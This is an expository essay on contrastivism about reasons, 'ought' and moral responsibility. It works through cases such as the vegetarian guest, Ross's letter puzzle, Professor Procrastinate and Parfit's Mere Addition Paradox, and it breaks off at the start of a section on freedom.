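# Contrastivism about reasons and moral responsibility: responsible for what, rather than what?

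## What contrastivism claims and what responsibility is usually thought to require

Contrastivism is the view that a concept applies, or fails to apply, only relative to a set of alternatives. Philosophers have defended it for knowledge, explanation, causation and obligation, and some extend it to reasons and moral responsibility. On this view, the question of whether someone is responsible is incomplete unless it specifies for what, and rather than what. Suppose a gunman forces a driver to flee, and the driver picks a crowded street over an empty one. The driver may be responsible for taking the crowded street rather than the empty one, but not for driving off rather than staying put.

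### From two places to three

Contrastivism is easiest to explain for normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an act or an attitude. On the ordinary picture (leaving the agent aside), a reason is a relation between a fact and the act it favours. Your having promised to return a book is simply a reason to return it. Contrastivists add a third element, a set of alternatives called the contrast class. Justin Snedegar, in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons* (2013), writes the relation as R(r, A, Q), meaning that the fact r is a reason for the act A out of the set of alternatives Q. Whether r is a reason for A may change when Q changes, even if r and A stay the same.

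Snedegar later wrote a book defending the view, and Alex Worsnip's review of it in *Philosophical Review* opens with an example. You have a splitting headache and are deciding how to spend the evening. The headache is a reason to read rather than go clubbing, but it does not seem to be a reason to read rather than knit. On Snedegar's view, it is a mistake to ask whether the headache is simply a reason to read, because a fact is a reason for an act only relative to alternatives.

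The reasons at issue are pro tanto reasons, which weigh in favour of an act without settling whether to do it. The contrastivist claims that whether the headache weighs in favour of reading at all depends on what else is in the set of alternatives. This differs from the unsurprising point that the balance of reasons shifts as the alternatives change.

A "rather than" claim states its third place explicitly. "r is a reason to do A rather than B" becomes R(r, A, {A, B}), with a contrast class of two members. Larger sets work the same way, and claims can usually be translated between the two forms. Snedegar shows how for knowledge in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism*. "She knows that p rather than q" becomes knowledge that p out of {p, q}, and knowledge that p out of {p, x, y, z} becomes knowledge that p rather than the single proposition "x or y or z". Snedegar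 treats the choice of form as inessential for most purposes. But translating {p, x, y, z} into a "rather than" claim and then back into a set leaves two members where there were four, and how finely the set divides the alternatives may matter for some concepts, including obligation, as a case about a letter will suggest.

The members of a contrast class must exclude one another. Talk of a reason to do A rather than B presupposes that doing B rules out doing A, since otherwise, Snedegar argues, there would be no point in saying "rather than". It very plausibly follows that a reason to do A out of {A, B} is also a reason not to do B out of that set. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, applies the same requirement to moral judgements, where the alternatives must be incompatible with each other and with the act being assessed. In a case that Sinnott-Armstrong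 takes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, someone who could have pulled ten people out of a burning building stops after nine. Rescuing at least nine people does not exclude rescuing ten, since whoever rescues ten does both, so a critic's comparison of the two makes sense only if the critic means rescuing exactly nine.

### Contrast classes and available alternatives

Everyone agrees that what people ought to do depends on what they can do. If the last bus has gone, nobody ought to catch it. Contrastivists make a different claim, that verdicts vary with the comparison being made even when the options available to the agent stay the same.

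The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about obligation. You can get to work by bicycle, bus or SUV, and the only things that matter are the environment and getting some exercise. The bicycle is best and the SUV worst. It seems true that you ought to take the bus rather than drive the SUV. A theory on which you ought to do only the best available thing has trouble explaining why, because the bus is not the best of your options. Contrastivists can explain it because they hold that, out of a given set of options, you ought to do the best one in that set. The bus is the best option in {bus, SUV} but not in {bus, bicycle}, even though all three ways of getting to work are available in both cases.

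A non-contrastivist can try to treat the comparison as a conditional, so that "you ought to take the bus rather than drive" just means "if you are going to do one or the other, you ought to take the bus". Snedegar, drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's work on knowledge, replies that "rather than" does not generally introduce a hidden "if". That is a good point about English, but someone could still say that the conditional captures all that a commuter needs to know, even if it is a poor translation. The bus case alone therefore does not force anyone to add a third place to the concept of obligation.

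Snedegar says in a footnote that, at a minimum, a contrastivist theory must not always take the contrast class to be everything the agent can do. A philosopher who always filled in Q that way would be using contrastivist notation without holding the thesis, since the verdict would change only when the agent's options did. A contrastivist can still use the full set on some occasions, and can even hold that certain moral verdicts always require it.

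### Alternatives as answers to a question

Contrastivists often explain where a set of alternatives comes from by pointing to a question. On the standard treatment in the theory of meaning, a question divides the possibilities into groups that do not overlap, one for each answer. The rule that alternatives exclude one another follows from this. "Is the bird a canary or a raven?" yields the set {canary, raven}, and "Is the bird a canary or a goldfinch?" yields {canary, goldfinch}. An observer who can see only that the bird is small and yellow may know the answer to the first question but not the second, even though the right answer to both is "a canary".

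For reasons and obligations, the question is a deliberative one about what to do, and an agent answers it by deciding. Snedegar (2019), in *Deliberation, Reasons, and Alternatives*, supports this with cases in which an agent has made only part of a plan. In these cases, whether it makes sense to use a consideration as a premise can vary with the deliberative question at issue. Snedegar argues that the best explanation is that reasons are relative to such questions.

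Thinking in terms of questions also shows that contrast classes can differ in which possibilities they leave out. If a host asks which beer you would like to try, wanting no beer is not among the answers, so a guest who says "none, thanks" rejects the question rather than answering it. In the same way, {canary, raven} omits crows, robots built to look like canaries, and the possibility that the observer is dreaming. Someone may know that the bird is a canary relative to {canary, raven} but not relative to a set that includes the robot.

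Questions can also divide the same possibilities more or less finely. The set {bird, not a bird} is coarse. A finer one separates canaries from goldfinches and crows, and robots from hallucinations. Seth Yalcin and Fabrizio Cariani call this a difference in resolution, and a puzzle that Alf Ross published in 1941 shows why it matters for ethics. You have promised a friend to mail a letter, so you ought to mail it. Mailing the letter entails mailing it or burning it, because any A entails "A or B". Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, has a rule that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. By this rule, you ought to mail the letter or burn it, and you could meet that obligation by burning it.

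Defenders of the rule usually accept that the conclusion is true and say it sounds wrong only because the speaker could have made a stronger claim. Contrastivists can instead reject the inference. "Mail it" and "mail it or burn it" are not mutually exclusive, so they cannot belong to the same contrast class. The first claim needs a set such as {mail it, leave it on the table, give it back, burn it}, while the second needs a set in which "mail it or burn it" is a single member. Inferring the second claim from the first therefore changes the set, like inferring that a man is tall for a professional basketball player because he is the tallest person at a family reunion. Contrastivists can add that the second claim is false, since "mail it or burn it" is not the best member of its set.

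The solution creates a problem, because the rule behind the puzzle also supports inferences that everyone wants to keep. For example, if you ought to return a book, and the only way to return it is to walk to the library, then you ought to walk to the library. A contrastivist who rejects the rule has to recover those inferences another way, and Cariani has developed a version of contrastivism that aims to do so.

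The driver's case shows both kinds of variation. The set {crowded street, empty street} leaves out staying put, and the set {drive off, stay put} combines the two streets into one option.

### What moral responsibility requires

Moral responsibility, in the sense used here, is the relation to one's conduct that makes praise or blame for it fitting. The term can also mean an obligation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes, as when someone says that a country has a moral responsibility to help an ally. Moral responsibility also differs from causal responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome without being the sort of agent whom anyone could properly hold to account. And if an adult flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect, she has caused the explosion, but her ignorance casts doubt on whether she is to blame for it.

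The switch case illustrates a knowledge condition: to be responsible for an outcome, an agent must have had some idea of what the act would bring about, or at least have been in a position to have one. Philosophers usually add a control condition. On one common reading, an agent controls an act only if the agent could have done otherwise, and many philosophers call that ability "free will".

Control in this sense is hard to reconcile with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Their best-known case is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither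 are the laws. So their consequences, including our present acts, are not up to us either. David Lewis had already objected in 1981 that the argument conflates different senses in which the laws are not up to us.

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. In 1930 Moritz Schlick, following Hume, argued that the opposite of freedom is compulsion, and that a person acts under compulsion when locked up, chained, or forced "at the point of a gun" to do what he otherwise would not do. Determinism alone does not compel anyone in this way. Some compatibilists, among them G. E. Moore in 1912 and A. J. Ayer in 1954, also argued that "you could have done otherwise" means that you would have done otherwise if you had so chosen, an analysis with forerunners in Hobbes and Hume. This analysis gives the wrong answer about severe compulsion. It may be true that a person with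 an overwhelming urge would have refrained if he had chosen to, yet he seems unable to refrain. Other compatibilists, following Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper, deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Their view is awkward for anyone who wants to treat responsibility as always being for one thing rather than another.

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute usually state the conditions for responsibility as two-place relations, so that an agent either controlled the act or did not, and either knew what would result or did not. Contrastivists can argue that if responsibility requires something contrastive, it is natural to expect responsibility to be contrastive too. Snedegar sees this pattern in Schaffer's work on the law: if causing an outcome is closely tied to being legally responsible for it, a contrastive account of causation leads naturally to a contrastive account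 of legal responsibility. A similar argument starts from knowledge. Suppose instead that the woman in the switch case knows she will set off either an explosion or a fire, but not which, and an explosion follows. She could rule out that nothing would happen, so she knew that there would be an explosion rather than no damage, but not that there would be an explosion rather than a fire. As far as the knowledge condition goes, then, she may be responsible for the explosion rather than no damage, but not for the explosion rather than a fire.

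This route works only if all the conditions concern the same contrast class. Suppose an agent has control over whether there is an explosion or nothing, but has knowledge that bears only on whether there will be an explosion or a fire. Then there is no comparison for which the control and knowledge conditions both hold. This sort of mismatch is easy to miss when we talk non-contrastively, and the chance to expose it is a good part of what contrastivism offers here.

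### Where the view came from

Contrastive theories appeared in several fields before anyone applied them to responsibility. In 1970 Aaron Sloman, in "Ought and Better", gave an early contrastive account of obligation, and Fred Dretske, in "Epistemic Operators", proposed an early version of the theory that knowing something depends on being able to rule out the relevant alternatives to it. Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) held that to explain an event is to explain why it happened rather than something else. Frank Jackson, in *On the Semantics and Logic of Obligation* (1985), gave a semantics for "ought" that rejects the rule behind Ross's puzzle. Schaffer argued in papers of 2004 and 2005 that knowledge is a three-place relation, and in 2005 he also defended a contrastive account of causation. His *The Contrast-Sensitivity of Knowledge Ascriptions* (2008) criticised the main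 attempts to explain the linguistic evidence with a two-place relation. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong brought the approach into ethics in works from "Classy Pyrrhonism" (2004) to "Free Contrastivism" (2012), which deals with freedom and responsibility. He combined it with relevance scepticism, a policy of suspending judgement about which contrast class is relevant. Snedegar's book *Contrastive Reasons* (2017) defends the claim that reasons are "always reasons to do one thing rather than another". Hallvard Lillehammer (2017), reviewing the book, found a strong case for taking the view very seriously, but wished that Snedegar had said more about the parallel with explanation.

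### The questions an assessor must answer

Anyone making or judging a contrastive claim about responsibility has to settle several questions in the right order, because an answer about one comparison doesn't help with a claim about another.

1. What act or outcome is at issue, and with what does the speaker compare it?
2. Which facts, if any, were reasons for the agent to do this rather than that?
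3. Was the agent free to do the one rather than the other, and free from what?
4. Does responsibility require an explanation of why the agent chose this rather than that, or is it enough that the agent chose?
5. Which outcome did the agent cause, and rather than which other? Threats, emergencies, addictions and cases with no alternative open make this question and the two before it much harder to answer.
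6. If the speaker named no comparison, which one should the assessor supply, and can anything justify that choice?
7. How much blame or praise, if any, does the verdict support, and what advice could the agent have drawn from it beforehand?

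## Deciding whether a fact is a reason for one act rather than another

The gunman's threat is a reason for the driver to drive off rather than stay put, but not to take the crowded street rather than the empty one, assuming that either street would satisfy the gunman. So the answer to "did the driver have a reason to do that?" depends on the alternative, and only the answer about the streets bears on blame for endangering the people in the crowd. Contrastivists take cases like this to show that reasons themselves are relative to alternatives. Their opponents think that ordinary reasons and their strengths explain the same verdicts.

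### The vegetarian guest

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument from language with a cook who is expecting a vegetarian guest. The guest's diet is a reason to make vegetable lasagne rather than roast duck, but not a reason to make lasagne rather than mushroom risotto. Both claims seem true, yet it is hard to say whether the guest's diet is a reason to make lasagne, full stop. As with the headache, contrastivists reply that the question leaves out the comparison.

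Opponents of contrastivism could say that "reason" is ambiguous and has a special contrastive sense only in "rather than" claims. Snedegar rejects this using a test for ambiguity adapted from Schaffer. People can naturally say that a sprained ankle gives you a reason to put on a brace and to do weights rather than go running. Here a single use of "reason" applies to one act without a stated alternative and another with one. Ambiguous words don't usually allow this, which is why "the bank was muddy and charged high fees" sounds odd.

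A better response keeps a single sense of "reason" and analyses contrastive claims in terms of strength: a fact is a reason for A rather than B if and only if it is a stronger reason for A than for B. The guest's diet is a stronger reason for lasagne than for duck, but an equally strong reason for lasagne and for risotto. It is therefore a reason for lasagne rather than duck, but not for lasagne rather than risotto, and we can say this without giving the reason relation a third place for the alternatives.

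Snedegar's main objection is that, on the rival view, "rather than" must have a meaning in reason claims that it lacks elsewhere. "Bob went to the store rather than to the gym" means, roughly, that he went to the store and not to the gym, and "Two plus two equals four rather than five" does not compare the strength of anything. This is a fair objection to the rival view as an account of what "rather than" means. It is weaker if the view is a theory of what makes the contrastive claims true, since a philosopher can grant that "rather than" never means "stronger than" and still hold that differences in strength explain the cook's two verdicts.

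The rival view has more trouble with distance. Suppose you are out of shape, live twenty miles from campus, and don't want to wear yourself out getting there. The distance is a reason to drive rather than bike, and also a reason to bike rather than run. On the rival view, the second claim means that the distance is a stronger reason to bike than to run, which implies that it is a reason to bike. But the distance counts against biking, and even more against running. A defender could repair the view by adding that a fact is also a reason for A rather than B if it is a stronger reason against B than against A. Snedegar acknowledges that the repaired version avoids this problem, so his only objection to it is the one about "rather than".

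Readings that keep the "and not" meaning of "rather than" do worse. Suppose that "a reason to drive rather than bike" means a reason to drive and not a reason to bike. If the distance is a reason to drive rather than bike, and also a reason to bike rather than run, then it both is and is not a reason to bike. Moving the "not" inward, so that the distance is a reason to drive and a reason not to bike, removes the contradiction but makes the distance both a reason to bike and a reason not to.

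The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued that one fact can be a reason both for and against the same act. For someone who loves talking to attractive people but hates being snubbed, a stranger's good looks may be a reason both to walk over and to stay away. Snedegar accepts the example but points out that it involves two desires, whereas the campus case involves only one, the desire not to get worn out. He therefore defends a narrower principle, Restricted Exclusivity, which says that a single objective cannot make one fact a reason both to do and not to do the same thing.

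Contrastivists avoid contradiction by keeping the comparison. If the distance is a reason to bike rather than run, it follows that the distance is a reason to bike when the options are {bike, run}, but not when they are {drive, bike}. When the options are driving and biking, the distance is a reason not to bike.

Claims about intentions may show a similar pattern. *Contrastive Intentions* discusses side effects that an agent knows about but does not seem to intend. In these cases, it can seem wrong to say that she intends to do something, but acceptable to say that she intends to do it rather than something else. This gives the contrastivist some independent evidence that dropping the comparison is a mistake. It also suggests that "and not" is at best a rough paraphrase of "rather than", which slightly weakens Snedegar's complaint against the rival.

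### Shallow and deep contrastivism

The repaired rival is hard to tell apart from a modest kind of contrastivism. Suppose that every fact favours or disfavours each act to some degree, on a scale from strongly against to strongly for. "A reason for A rather than B" is then true when the fact puts A higher on the scale than B. Snedegar calls a view like this shallow contrastivism. On this view, the word "reason" expresses a relation that includes alternatives, but that relation rests on a relation of favouring that does not include them. According to deep contrastivism, the contrastive relation does not reduce to a non-contrastive one. Snedegar prefers the deep view, though he does not claim that the evidence from language establishes it. His book *Contrastive Reasons* also argues directly against non-contrastive favouring.

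You can use a thermometer to find which of two rooms is warmer, but you need a cut-off to say that either room is warm. Similarly, anyone who thinks that facts favour acts without comparison to alternatives needs a zero point on the scale, above which a fact counts in favour of an act and below which it counts against. A deep contrastivist needs only the order, so it matters a great deal whether there is a principled place to put the zero.

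### Better than what? The argument from promotion

In *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, Snedegar (2013) starts from a popular idea about reasons, that you have a reason to do something when doing it would promote some objective. On some theories the objectives are whatever the agent desires, and on others they are values such as happiness or justice. A natural next step is to say that an act promotes an objective when it makes the objective more probable. But this requires a baseline, something the act makes the objective more probable than. Snedegar tries several baselines and finds that none of them works.

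In 2007, Mark Schroeder answered that the act must do better than doing nothing. But people sometimes have reasons to do nothing, and doing nothing cannot do better than itself.

Stephen Finlay answered that the act, A, must do better than not doing A. This allows for reasons to do nothing, but there are usually many ways of not doing something. "Better than not doing A" could mean better than everything else the agent could do, better than whatever the agent would have done instead, or better than an average of the other options, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each.

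Snedegar borrows a test case from Jeff Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo. Debbie can press one of three buttons. Pressing A or B will satisfy a desire of hers, and pressing C will not. She presses A, and if she hadn't, she would have pressed B. Her desire clearly gives her a reason to press A rather than C. But it gives her no reason to press A if having such a reason requires that A do better than everything else she could do, or better than what she would have done instead, because A does no better than B.

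Averaging does not help with the problem, which arises even without ties. Suppose you want Thai food and there are three places you might go.

| Restaurant | Chance that you go there | Chance of Thai food if you do |
|---|---|---|
| Thai Patio | 60% | 0.9 |
| Spicy Thai BBQ | 30% | 0.2 |
| Zankou Chicken | 10% | 0 |

If you don't go to Spicy Thai BBQ, your chance of getting Thai food is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.7, or about 0.77, which is far higher than the 0.2 chance if you do go. So on the averaging reading, your desire gives you no reason to go to Spicy Thai BBQ, though it does give you a reason to go there rather than to Zankou Chicken.

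Snedegar's proposal is to stop looking for a single baseline and let the contrast class supply the comparison. He defines reasons for and reasons against separately, because a contrast class that contains A need not contain "not A":

- A fact r is a reason for A out of Q if and only if, for some objective X, r explains why A promotes X better than every other member of Q does.
- A fact r is a reason against A out of Q if and only if, for some objective X, r explains why at least one other member of Q promotes X better than A does.

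"Explains" here means that r is part of what makes it true that one act does better than another, whether or not anybody notices. If promoting an objective X means raising its probability, then a reason for A requires P(X | A) > P(X | B) for every other alternative B in the set, and a reason against A requires P(X | A) < P(X | B) for at least one.

In the encyclopedia's example, you can relieve hunger by giving to an unreliable charity or a reliable one, or you can buy yourself an expensive dinner. The unreliable charity gets donations to where they should go only 20% of the time. Suppose you have $100 and the reliable charity succeeds 95% of the time. The expected relief is then $20 from the unreliable charity, $95 from the reliable one, and nothing from the dinner. The fact that the unreliable charity sometimes feeds people is a reason to give to it rather than buy the dinner, but not a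 reason to give to it rather than to the reliable charity. When you compare all three options, hunger relief gives you a reason against giving to the unreliable charity and no reason for it.

According to the encyclopedia, non-contrastive views imply that the aim of relieving hunger gives you no reason at all to donate to the unreliable charity. That is true if donating must relieve hunger better than everything else you could do, but not if it only has to do better than what you would have done instead. On the second reading, you do have a reason to donate if you would otherwise have bought the dinner.

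On the averaging reading, let p be the chance that you give to the reliable charity if you don't give to the unreliable one. You have a reason to give to the unreliable charity when 20 is more than 95p, which is when p is below about 0.21. So a donor who would almost certainly have spent the money on dinner has a reason to give to the unreliable charity, while a more generous donor has none. It is strange for the case for a charity to depend on how selfish the donor is. The contrastive claims are the same for both donors, so this dependence seems a better argument for Snedegar's view than the flat verdict of "no reason" is.

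A non-contrastivist could also adopt a weaker standard, on which a fact is a reason for an act whenever the act does better than something else the agent could do. The unreliable charity does better than the dinner, so there is a reason to give to it. But the reliable charity does better than the unreliable one, so by similar reasoning there is also a reason against giving to the unreliable one. Both reasons come from the single objective of relieving hunger, which violates Restricted Exclusivity.

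How much that matters is unclear. Lillehammer could not see exactly what is at stake in calling something a very weak reason rather than no reason at all, and suspected that the issue is a matter of weighing theoretical drawbacks. A donor who hears that there is something to be said for the unreliable charity and something against it will probably not be puzzled. But she will probably understand the remark by supplying the comparisons herself (better than dinner, worse than the other charity), as a contrastivist would expect.

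Snedegar's definition also has an awkward consequence when options tie. Out of {lasagne, risotto, duck}, lasagne and risotto are equally good for feeding the guest, so the guest's diet is not a reason to make either one out of that set. It is only a reason against duck. Likewise, Debbie's desire gives her no reason to press A out of all three buttons, which sounds a lot like the verdict that Snedegar held against his opponents. He replies that, unlike them, he can still say that Debbie has a reason to press A rather than C, to press B rather than C, and to do "A or B" out of {A or B, C}. The result is easy to accept in the cook's case, since the guest's vegetarian diet rules out duck but leaves the choice between lasagne and risotto open.

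### "There is no reason to eat your car"

The strict definition is useful for claims such as "there's no reason to cry over spilled milk". Schroeder noticed that many of these claims seem true even though some consideration nearly always favors the act. In a standard example, a car contains plenty of iron, which people need, so there appears to be a reason, however ridiculous, to eat your car. On Schroeder's pragmatic explanation, the reason exists but is so weak that people naturally speak as if it did not.

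Snedegar instead treats "there is no reason to" like any other reason claim, so it is true when no fact is a reason for the act out of the relevant contrast class. Suppose someone short of iron is choosing between eating the car and taking an iron tablet. The tablet is a far better way to get iron, so the car's iron content is not a reason to eat the car out of that set. But it is a reason to eat the car out of {eat the car, eat a wooden chair}. The same fact can therefore be a reason in one conversation and not in another without anyone saying anything false.

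Defenders of Schroeder's view can reply that stress and context often draw attention to one comparison without changing what a sentence means. If that is happening here, the reason that seemed missing was there all along, and the speaker was ignoring it. Such claims fit contrastivism well but do little to establish it.

### "Ought" and the letter again

In *Contrastivism about reasons and ought* (2015), Snedegar treats "ought" the same way as reasons. On his view, the commuter from earlier ought to take the bus rather than drive the SUV, but not rather than cycle.

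A reason depends on how the options rank for one objective, while "ought" depends on how they rank overall. Suppose it is raining and the commuter wants to stay dry on the way to the bus stop. The rain is a reason to drive rather than take the bus, even if the commuter ought to take the bus rather than drive. Likewise, someone accused of wrongdoing may have had a reason to do what he did rather than the alternative, and still have been wrong to do it.

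Getting from reasons to "ought" therefore requires knowing how much each objective matters. Snedegar's definitions specify when a fact is a reason but not how much weight it has. Lillehammer notes that the book calls for an account of the relative importance of objectives, and that Snedegar "cheerfully admits" to having none.

Analysing Ross's puzzle also requires some numbers. Contrastivists reject the step from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it". They can add that the conclusion is false, but that claim is less secure.

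Suppose that mailing the letter is worth 10, giving it back 6, leaving it on the table 3, and burning it 0. Snedegar assumes what he calls Disjunction Boundedness, the principle that "A or B" ranks no higher than the better of A and B and no lower than the worse. "Mail it or burn it" could then be worth anything from 0 to 10. If you are 90% likely to mail the letter given that you do one or the other, the expected value of "mail it or burn it" is 9, which makes it the best option in {mail it or burn it, give it back, leave it on the table}. If the chance of mailing is only 50%, its expected value is 5, and giving the letter back is better.

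On an expected-value ranking, the conclusion may be true. The inference is still invalid, because the premise can be true when the conclusion is false. A contrastivist who wants the conclusion to be false in every case like this one could require that every way of doing what you ought to do be acceptable. Burning the letter is not acceptable, however unlikely you are to do it.

How the options are grouped makes a practical difference in a case that Snedegar takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review an important new book, but if she accepts the invitation, she will very probably never write the review. If she declines, someone less qualified will write it. The fact that she procrastinates seems to be a reason for her to decline out of {decline, accept}, but not out of {decline, accept and write, accept and don't write}.

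Suppose that her review would be worth 10, the other person's 6, and no review 0, and that she has a 10% chance of writing hers if she accepts. Accepting is then worth 1 on average, so declining, which is worth 6, is better. But if we divide accepting into "accept and write" and "accept and not write", the first is worth 10, which is more than declining. Both calculations are correct. Someone who blames her for declining relies on the finer division, but it is a separate question whether that division is also the right one for advising her.

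### Which verdicts carry over

If a verdict about one contrast class never implied anything about another, deliberation would be hopeless. Suppose Bill's high blood pressure is a reason for him to order fish out of {fish, pork, beef}. If the waiter then tells him the pork has run out, Bill should not have to reconsider whether his blood pressure is a reason to order fish rather than beef. Similarly, if wanting to get in shape makes it sensible to jog to the café rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive, nobody needs to work out separately whether to jog rather than drive.

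Snedegar's definitions guarantee all of this, but the claim that reasons are relative to contrast classes does not guarantee any of it by itself. Snedegar assumes that how well an act promotes an objective does not depend on which other acts are in the contrast class, so the class determines which acts to compare without changing how they rank. The table shows which inferences hold when the fact and the objective stay the same.

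| From | To | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| For A out of {A, B, C} | For A out of {A, B} | Yes. A beats B and C, so it beats B. |
| For A out of {A, B} | For A out of {A, B, C} | No. C may be better than A. |
| For A rather than B, and for B rather than C | For A rather than C | Yes, if the ranking is transitive. |
| Against A out of {A, B} | Against A out of {A, B, C} | Yes. B is still better than A. |
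| Against A out of {A, B, C} | Against A out of {A, B} | No. Perhaps only C is better than A. |
| For A out of {A, B, C} | For A out of {A, B or C} | Yes, given Disjunction Boundedness. |
| For A out of {A, B or C} | For A out of {A, B, C} | No. Procrastinate's case is a counterexample. |

The charity example shows how inferences about reasons can fail when the contrast class grows or shrinks. Hunger relief is a reason to choose the unreliable charity when the dinner is the only alternative, but not when the reliable charity is also an option. With all three options, hunger relief is a reason against choosing the unreliable charity, but not once the reliable charity is removed.

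Claims that a fact is a reason for one act rather than another form a chain only if they share an objective. Suppose your office is ten miles away. The distance is a reason to take an expensive taxi rather than the bus, because the taxi is faster. It is also a reason to take the bus rather than a cheap taxi, because any taxi fare adds up over ten miles. It doesn't follow that the distance is a reason to take the expensive taxi rather than the cheap one, and if the two taxis are equally fast, it isn't. The two claims about the bus depend on different objectives, saving time and saving money.

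Snedegar considers an apparent counterexample to the inference from {A, B, C} to {A, B}. You want to pick the brightest of three colours, and because of how human vision works, A looks brighter than B only when C is also in view. So you seem to have a reason to pick A out of all three, but not out of A and B alone. Snedegar replies that C can be left out of the comparison but remain in view, in which case A still looks brighter than B.

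This distinction matters to anyone judging what an agent did. Comparing the driver's choice of street with just one alternative leaves the traffic, the gunman and everything else about the situation as they were. It doesn't mean imagining a city in which that alternative was the only other street.

"Ought" claims raise the same problem. According to the encyclopedia, contrastivists who have dealt with it use the same kind of solution, a ranking of the alternatives that does not vary with the contrast class. If you ought to do the best act in the set, and A is the best of {A, B, C}, then A is also the best of {A, B}, so you ought to do A in either case.

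### If "better than" is not transitive

Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, doubt that "better than" is transitive. Their cases often come from population ethics, and Snedegar's book has a chapter on them. Here is a version of Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox with invented numbers.

| World | Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million | 100 |
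| A+ | The same people, plus 1 million others at level 40 | 140 million | 70 |
| B | 2 million people at level 80 | 160 million | 80 |

Suppose someone's judgements about three populations form a cycle. She thinks A+ is better than A, because nobody in A loses anything and the extra people have lives worth living. She thinks B is better than A+, because it has more welfare, shared more equally. And she thinks A is better than B, because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

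Lillehammer credits the contrastive view with explaining how "more reason than" could be intransitive even though the relation of being a reason is not. On this explanation, the importance of an objective can depend on which options are being compared. In the example, average welfare might matter when the choice is between A and B, but not when it is between A and A+, where the average falls only because of the added people. Total welfare and average welfare each rank the three worlds transitively, and only their importance changes from one comparison to another.

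Reasons that come from one objective are therefore still transitive. The greater total is a reason to choose B rather than A+, A+ rather than A, and B rather than A. But "ought" claims are no longer transitive, because she ought to choose B rather than A+ and A+ rather than A, yet A rather than B.

Choosing among all three worlds is harder still, because if the pairwise judgements stand, every world is worse than some other and none is best. One could say that the three-way comparison has its own weights, which make one world, say B, the best. Then she ought to choose B from {A, A+, B} but not from {A, B}, so the inference from the larger set to the smaller one also fails. Snedegar's chapter lists "What should I do?" among its remaining questions.

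If the ranking of options by a single objective were intransitive, a fact could be a reason for A rather than B, and for B rather than C, without being a reason for A rather than C. But a reason for A rather than B or C would still be a reason for A rather than B, because an option that is better than both B and C is better than B. This requires only that the comparison between A and B stay the same whatever else is in the set.

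### Acting without considering alternatives

Andrew Jordan objects that some good acts don't involve alternatives. A virtuous person whose pet is sick sees that taking it to the vet is the thing to do. She does not weigh this against the cost, and it would be a mistake to do so. Her reason for going does not seem to be relative to any particular set of alternatives.

The encyclopedia replies that this is a problem only if the options the agent is considering determine the contrast class, and they need not. A neighbour can truly say that the pet's illness was a reason to go to the vet rather than wait until Monday, even if the owner never considered waiting. This is a good reply for claims that other people make about the agent, which include most judgements of responsibility.

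It is harder to reconcile with Snedegar's later argument that reasons are relative to the questions an agent deliberates about. Whole-hearted agents don't seem to be deliberating. Perhaps the owner does face a question, "what shall I do about the dog?", and answers it immediately. A question can have several possible answers even if the person answering it hasn't thought about each one. But Jordan is also making an ethical claim, that considering alternatives would be misguided. If saving money is one of the owner's objectives, Snedegar's definition makes the vet's fee a reason for her to stay at home rather than go. Many people would say that the fee should not count at all.

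Lillehammer raises a similar worry about considerations too offensive or ridiculous to count as reasons at all, such as a supposed reason to decapitate one's enemies and put their heads on sticks. He suggests that whether to recognise even a very weak reason here may be partly an ethical question about what we should be prepared to think and say. Snedegar's definition leaves such questions to whatever theory supplies the list of objectives.

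It is also doubtful whether every reason involves promoting something. Valuing friendship, for example, seems to give you reasons to treat your friends well rather than to create as many friendships as possible. Snedegar answers that options can also be ranked by how well they respect a value. Going into a burning building to save someone shows more respect for human life than just calling the emergency services, which shows more than walking past. This kind of ranking supports the same inferences as a ranking by promotion. He adds that having two reason relations, one contrastive and one not, would be unattractive.

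Lillehammer dismisses the appeal to unity as "just talk". He also objects that even if a ranking can represent these reasons, deliberating only in terms of promoting values may be a mistake, because we may overlook some genuine reasons. Snedegar suggests that for some promises, keeping the promise may rank first, with every other option tied for last. The promise would then give you no reason to break it with a warning and an apology rather than just fail to turn up. Most people would think it does give you one, so the ranking has to distinguish better from worse ways of breaking a promise.

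Lillehammer's most basic criticism is that Snedegar never settles what objectives are. They might be desires, values or something else, and Snedegar would like his theory to work with any of them. But perhaps we cannot say what the objectives are without already knowing what reasons people have. That would cast doubt on the idea that objectives explain contrastive reasons, though the theory would still be coherent. The choice of objectives can also change a verdict about an individual. If the driver enjoys frightening pedestrians, a simple desire-based theory implies that the crowd was a reason to take the crowded street rather than the empty one. A theory that recognises only genuine values implies that the crowd was only a reason to take the empty street rather than the crowded one.

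## Deciding whether the agent was free to do one thing rather than another

A driver may have a strong reason to take an empty street rather than a crowded one, but if the police have closed the empty street, nobody can fairly blame him for not taking it. On the usual view, a reason to do one thing rather than another bears on blame only if the agent was free to do either. In "Free Contrastivism" (2012), Sinnott-Armstrong argues that claims about freedom are themselves incomplete until we specify what the agent was free from, and what the agent was free to do rather than what else.

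### Free from what

Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Contrastivism #2 (Free Will)*, an introductory lecture, imagines a customer in a restaurant who asks whether a table is free and then whether the rolls are free. The table is free if nobody has reserved it, and the rolls are free if they cost nothing. In both cases, to call something free is to say that no relevant barrier stands in the way, and only the barrier differs. Applied to acts, and with some help from Hume, this gives two kinds of freedom:

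- An agent has freedom from causation when no cause prevents her from doing the act or from not doing it. Determinism rules this out.
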